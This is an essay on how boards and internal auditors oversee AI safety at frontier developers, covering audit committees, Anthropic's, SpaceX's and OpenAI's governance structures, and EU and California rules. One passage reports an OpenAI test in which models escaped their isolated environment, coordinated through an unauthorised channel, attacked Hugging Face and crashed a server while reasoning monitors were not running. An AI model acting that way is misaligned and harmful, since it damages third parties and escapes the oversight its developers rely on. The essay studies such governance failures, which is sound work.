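Many audit committees may not be ready to oversee AI. Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, a joint survey with the Center for Audit Quality, drew close to 250 responses from committee chairs and members. AI governance was among their top three priorities, but 82% described their oversight of it as emerging or limited. Asked which skill would most improve their committee, 70% named technology, including AI. *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI* (Cohn, 2026) reported the results in September 2026.

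In Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026), 57% of audit partners, who lead outside audits, name AI governance as one of the biggest challenges for audit committees. 51% name cybersecurity, and 36% name finance transformation.

These numbers warrant caution because Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality both gain if directors feel that they need more help. Deloitte sells audits and advice on AI governance, and the Center for Audit Quality calls itself "the voice of the public company audit profession" in Anti-Fraud Collaboration's *The Role of the Internal Auditor*. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) also recruited respondents through a newsletter, so directors interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. True readiness could well be lower than the survey suggests as a result.

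A bigger limitation is that most of these directors presumably oversee companies that use AI, for example to answer customers or process invoices. Directors of a frontier AI developer may know more, because AI is the company's whole business, but they also have a much harder task. Asking whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen is harder than asking whether a bank's chatbot gives wrong answers about fees. The survey shows that audit committees in general lack confidence, but it doesn't show what any particular AI developer's committee understands.

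### A committee of safety experts

The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose a different solution in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. They studied the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and they doubt that these companies' unusual structures protect safety. Their main evidence is that safety staff left OpenAI. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned as leaders of its Superalignment team, which the company had created the year before to work on the safety of future AI systems.

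Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law so that every AI startup must have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety, from universities, AI laboratories or other private companies. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board, require periodic audits and set up a structure to hold management accountable. Fan and Nguyen compare its responsibility for safety audits to an audit committee's work on the accounts. A national association of venture capital firms could keep a public list of candidates.

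Fan and Nguyen concede that the rule would cost startups money they need for building models, but they think the danger justifies it. The cost seems manageable for a company that spends billions on computing. A startup with ten employees would have a much harder time finding three qualified directors, and they don't set a minimum company size for the rule.

Independence is a larger problem because AI safety is a small field. An expert from another laboratory may be a former colleague of the people whose work the committee examines, or may work for a competitor. Fan and Nguyen describe the venture capital world as tight-knit, which makes its trade association an odd place to keep the list. Their legal analogy is also weaker than they suggest. They cite an SEC regulation as requiring public companies to have audit, compensation and nominating committees, but the passages they quote require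 companies to disclose whether they have them. The requirement to have an audit committee comes from other rules.

The proposal also doesn't specify who would carry out the audits. If managers did, the experts could understand the reports but would still depend on management for the facts. Their expertise therefore doesn't remove the need for internal auditors.

### Three ways to divide the work

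A board could give internal audit of safety to its audit committee, to a safety committee, or to both with different duties. The table shows what each arrangement would involve.

| | Audit committee | Safety committee | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives safety findings | Audit committee | Safety committee | Safety committee |
| Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the head of the auditors | Audit committee | Safety committee | Audit committee |
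| Expertise in AI | Usually has to hire advisers | Has its own, if it recruits well | Has its own, if it recruits well |
| Main danger | Directors accept a bad technical explanation | Directors defend rules they approved | Each committee leaves a problem to the other |

The case for the audit committee is that it already exists in every listed company, can hire its own advisers, and has some distance from the safety work. In the invented example of the March model, nobody needs to understand AI to see that the auditors' report of skipped tests and a false memo is serious. An accountant who has spent years asking for the documents behind an explanation may be better suited to receive that report than a researcher who knows the tests and finds the excuse plausible.

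A safety committee would be better at judging whether the January results still held for the March model, which the accountant can't do. An expert could ask what had changed in between and whether small changes have altered the results of such tests before. The committee would also have time for these questions, since it would not have to review the accounts in the same meeting. But if it had recommended the safety framework to the board, as Fan and Nguyen propose, its members would be overseeing an audit of their own work and might be reluctant to hear that the framework was too weak.

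Dividing the work between two committees would deal with that conflict. The safety committee would read the findings and decide what the company should do about them. The audit committee would appoint the chief audit executive, set her pay, protect her from dismissal and check that every serious finding received an answer. This would guard against both failures described above. At WorldCom an executive had power over the auditor examining his work, and at Boeing no committee regularly discussed the main danger.

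The drawback is that the auditor would have to satisfy two committees, and each might assume that the other was handling a difficult case. Sending findings with the highest rating to both committees, and having the full board decide if they disagreed, could reduce this risk. A company with only five directors would gain little from dividing the work, because the same people would probably sit on both committees.

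No study compares these arrangements at AI developers, so any ranking rests on the two corporate cases and general reasoning. For a company with enough independent directors, dividing the work looks best. A smaller board that has to choose could reasonably start with the audit committee while its auditors mostly check whether the company follows its own rules. Once the auditors begin to judge whether those rules are good enough, the directors who read their reports will need to know a good deal about AI.

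## What AI developers have and what rules require

Schuett wrote in 2024 that no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function. Since then, stock exchange rules on audit committees have come to cover xAI, whose parent SpaceX went public in June 2026, and Anthropic, which went public that November. It is less clear whether anyone inside these companies audits AI safety. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone independent was checking developers' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outsiders mostly tested particular models or certified information security.

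The position in early December 2026 looks like this:

| Company | Audit committee | Internal audit | Does either cover AI safety? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Required since November 2026 | Not required, unclear whether it exists | Unclear, but the board has a safety and risk committee |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Required since June 2026 | Not required, unclear whether it exists | Unclear |
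| OpenAI | Promised, not publicly confirmed | Unclear | Unclear, but the nonprofit that controls OpenAI has a safety committee |
| Alphabet (owns Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

### Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed its prospectus, and it amended the document on November 17. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

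Under the rules of the exchange it chose, Anthropic must have an audit committee but not an internal audit function. The NYSE would have required both.

Anthropic may have gone further than Nasdaq requires, but press coverage of the filing doesn't show whether it has. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, doesn't mention internal audit but describes a board committee on safety and risk. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Fan and Nguyen want a panel of AI safety experts, which this committee is not, though Narasimhan knows how a regulated company handles dangerous products. Anthropic cited his work on more than 35 new medicines when it announced his appointment.

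Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special classes of stock that determine who can replace the company's directors. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The other class belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In practice, the Trust picks four of the seven directors and the founders pick three (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

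Public investors share the other 49.9% of the general votes, so they can't outvote the founders unless the founders disagree among themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that the founders lose their share once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. The Trust's share has no end date. In October, four of the five trustee seats were filled by a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist.

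If Anthropic's directors learned that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had approved a release based on a false memo, the four directors chosen by the Trust could outvote the other three and dismiss him. The founders could not use their 50.1% to remove those four. Few companies with powerful founders have a check like this.

The Trust has weak points, though. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted shortly before the listing that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. He would therefore have decided a three-to-three split. The agreement that governs the Trust wasn't public either, so outsiders could not check how shareholders might dissolve it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. In 2023, OpenAI's employees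 helped reverse their board's decision by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees would have votes as well as that threat.

The Trust is also not closely involved in decisions about models. Its trustees have a right to advance notice of certain major actions by the board, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). But they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If the board doesn't make that decision, its members need someone to tell them when managers have made it badly.

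Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, and it has used the resulting exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. Neither she nor her brother, Dario Amodei, could sit on the audit committee.

### SpaceX and xAI

Directors at SpaceX are in a much weaker position. *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from the Council of Institutional Investors to Elon Musk and his board, set out the objections of pension funds and other large investors shortly before the listing. Musk controlled 85.1% of the votes before the offering. Each share in his class carries ten votes, and the class separately elects 51% of the directors. He was to be chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer, and under the proposed charter only the holders of that class could remove him from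 those positions. Musk owns most of the class, so he could not be removed without his consent.

SpaceX planned to use the exemptions for controlled companies, under which only its audit committee has to be independent. The council objected because it wants two thirds of the board and all members of the main committees to be independent.

An audit committee that received an alarming report about an xAI model could question the managers, hire its own experts and put its concerns on record. Neither the committee nor the full board could dismiss Musk, and he could replace the committee's members at the next election of directors. Internal audit would still be of some use to SpaceX, since Musk might want to know whether his managers are hiding problems from him, but it would do much less about problems he already knows of and accepts.

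SpaceX's shareholders would also struggle to enforce directors' duties in court, which Boeing's shareholders managed to do. SpaceX has moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas, and its proposed bylaws let shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they hold at least 3% of the company. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It sold only part of the company, so a 3% stake at the offering price would cost more than $2.25 billion. A few giant funds could afford that, but the small shareholders who often bring such suits could not.

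### OpenAI

OpenAI has no listed shares, so the exchanges' rules don't apply to it. Its main obligations come from agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who allowed it to restructure in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors.

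The agreements require an Audit & Risk committee made up entirely of independent directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found no public confirmation of the committee's existence or membership. The committee may well exist, since a private company doesn't have to publish this information. But outsiders can't check whether it oversees internal auditors or whether the risks it covers include those from models.

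More is public about the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. It can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence so far that a board committee can slow down an AI developer, but it is Kolter's own account, and OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the delays occurred.

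The committee may have trouble getting the information it needs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that it has any staff to help it oversee the company. A chief audit executive with a small team could provide that help, but would usually report to the company's board rather than to the Foundation.

Such a team might have caught the problems behind an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27, but advised that there was no need to stop. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched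 it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors, which check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these tests.

Internal auditors could have found that last failure without knowing much about cyberattacks. They would have needed a list of the tests the monitors should cover and the logs of the tests they did cover. The advice of June 27 is harder to audit, because somebody has to judge how serious the warning signs looked at the time. The agents' first known messages date from May 12, so an annual audit in the autumn would have come too late unless the previous one had already found the gap in monitoring. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier escapes.

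Sam Altman has no block of votes with which to replace OpenAI's directors, so in that respect they could act against him. The Foundation could remove any director who protected him, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be overseeing themselves. The Foundation directors who don't sit on both boards are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Day to day, Altman or a person he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the safety committee can step in, according to Stokel-Walker.

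### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet and Meta, which are older listed companies, both have audit committees and internal audit functions, which qualifies Schuett's statement. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which has plenty of internal auditors, but they don't necessarily examine whether DeepMind's researchers ran the tests that its safety framework requires. Auditors at a company of that size could fill their annual plan with advertising revenue, data protection and payroll. A committee charter that mentions "risk" in general wouldn't guarantee that auditors check the safety tests either, given how Boeing's audit committee understood the word.

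Whether directors can act against a founder depends on who holds the shareholder votes. Lichtenberg traces Anthropic's share structure partly to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, and explains that having several classes of stock usually lets founders keep most of the votes after selling shares to the public. Directors could dismiss a chief executive who holds such a majority, but he could then elect new directors who would reinstate him. An audit committee can inform and embarrass such a founder, but it can overrule him only as long as he chooses not to replace the directors.

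### What the rules require

Schuett also called for regulation, and the rules adopted since then do part of what he proposed. The closest to his proposal is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its Commitment 8 covers responsibility for "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Signatories must decide who manages these risks, who supports and monitors those managers, who oversees the whole process at board level, and who provides assurance to the overseers. These roles largely match the Three Lines Model. The Code names an audit committee as a possible overseer and a chief audit executive, supported by "an internal audit function, or equivalent", as a possible provider of assurance.

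The words "or equivalent" can be read broadly. Gomez and colleagues note that signatories can choose who does the assurance work and how to organise it. A company could claim that a team in its safety department is equivalent, though it would be hard to argue that such a team is independent of the people it checks.

The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers that offer the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way. The Act itself does not mention internal audit for these models.

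California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and its use of outside assessors. The law doesn't specify what those practices must be, and it doesn't require an audit committee or internal audit.

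SB 53 does more for employees who want to report a danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The law doesn't guarantee the channel to employees whose jobs don't involve these risks. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This meets Schuett's third reason for wanting internal audit, which was to get such reports to directors. The law doesn't specify who must investigate the reports, so a legal department that answers to the chief executive could do it. Directors would then see the complaint together with management's version of the facts.

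OpenAI has had a *Preparedness Framework* for years, and in May 2026 it added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. Not For Private Gain considers the newer framework weaker. The older one commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while the newer one only states that it "may solicit and obtain input". The older one also applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models released to others. Breaking the newer one can lead to penalties under SB 53, so an auditor who checked only for legal violations would be applying the easier standard. A board that wants to know whether the company keeps its promises should have the auditors check compliance with both.

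In the latest set of promises, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House in autumn 2026. *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* (유, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary principles that extend safety management from companies' internal checks to outside audits and board oversight. The commitment has some value as a common baseline because it includes Meta, which stayed out of the EU Code. But voluntary principles carry no penalty of their own, and the promise of board oversight is easy to meet in form, since all six companies have boards.

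None of these rules clearly requires an AI developer to have internal auditors who examine safety and report to independent directors. The EU Code comes closest, but a company can decline to sign it.

### What an outside reviewer could add

Directors who read only the company's own account of its risks may miss things an outsider would tell them. Suppose a developer reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An outside reviewer might agree but give a different reason, that the models aren't yet capable enough to do such harm, however well the safeguards work.

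For a director, the reason a model's risk is low matters at least as much as the conclusion that it is low. Risk kept low by good safeguards may stay low when the next model arrives, but an assurance that rests on a model's weak abilities becomes less useful with each more capable model.

Internal auditors could reach the same view if they had the same evidence, and they could check every month whether the safeguards had improved. They might find it harder to write so bluntly about their own employer, but the outside reviewer would see only what the company chose to show and could not make it fix anything.
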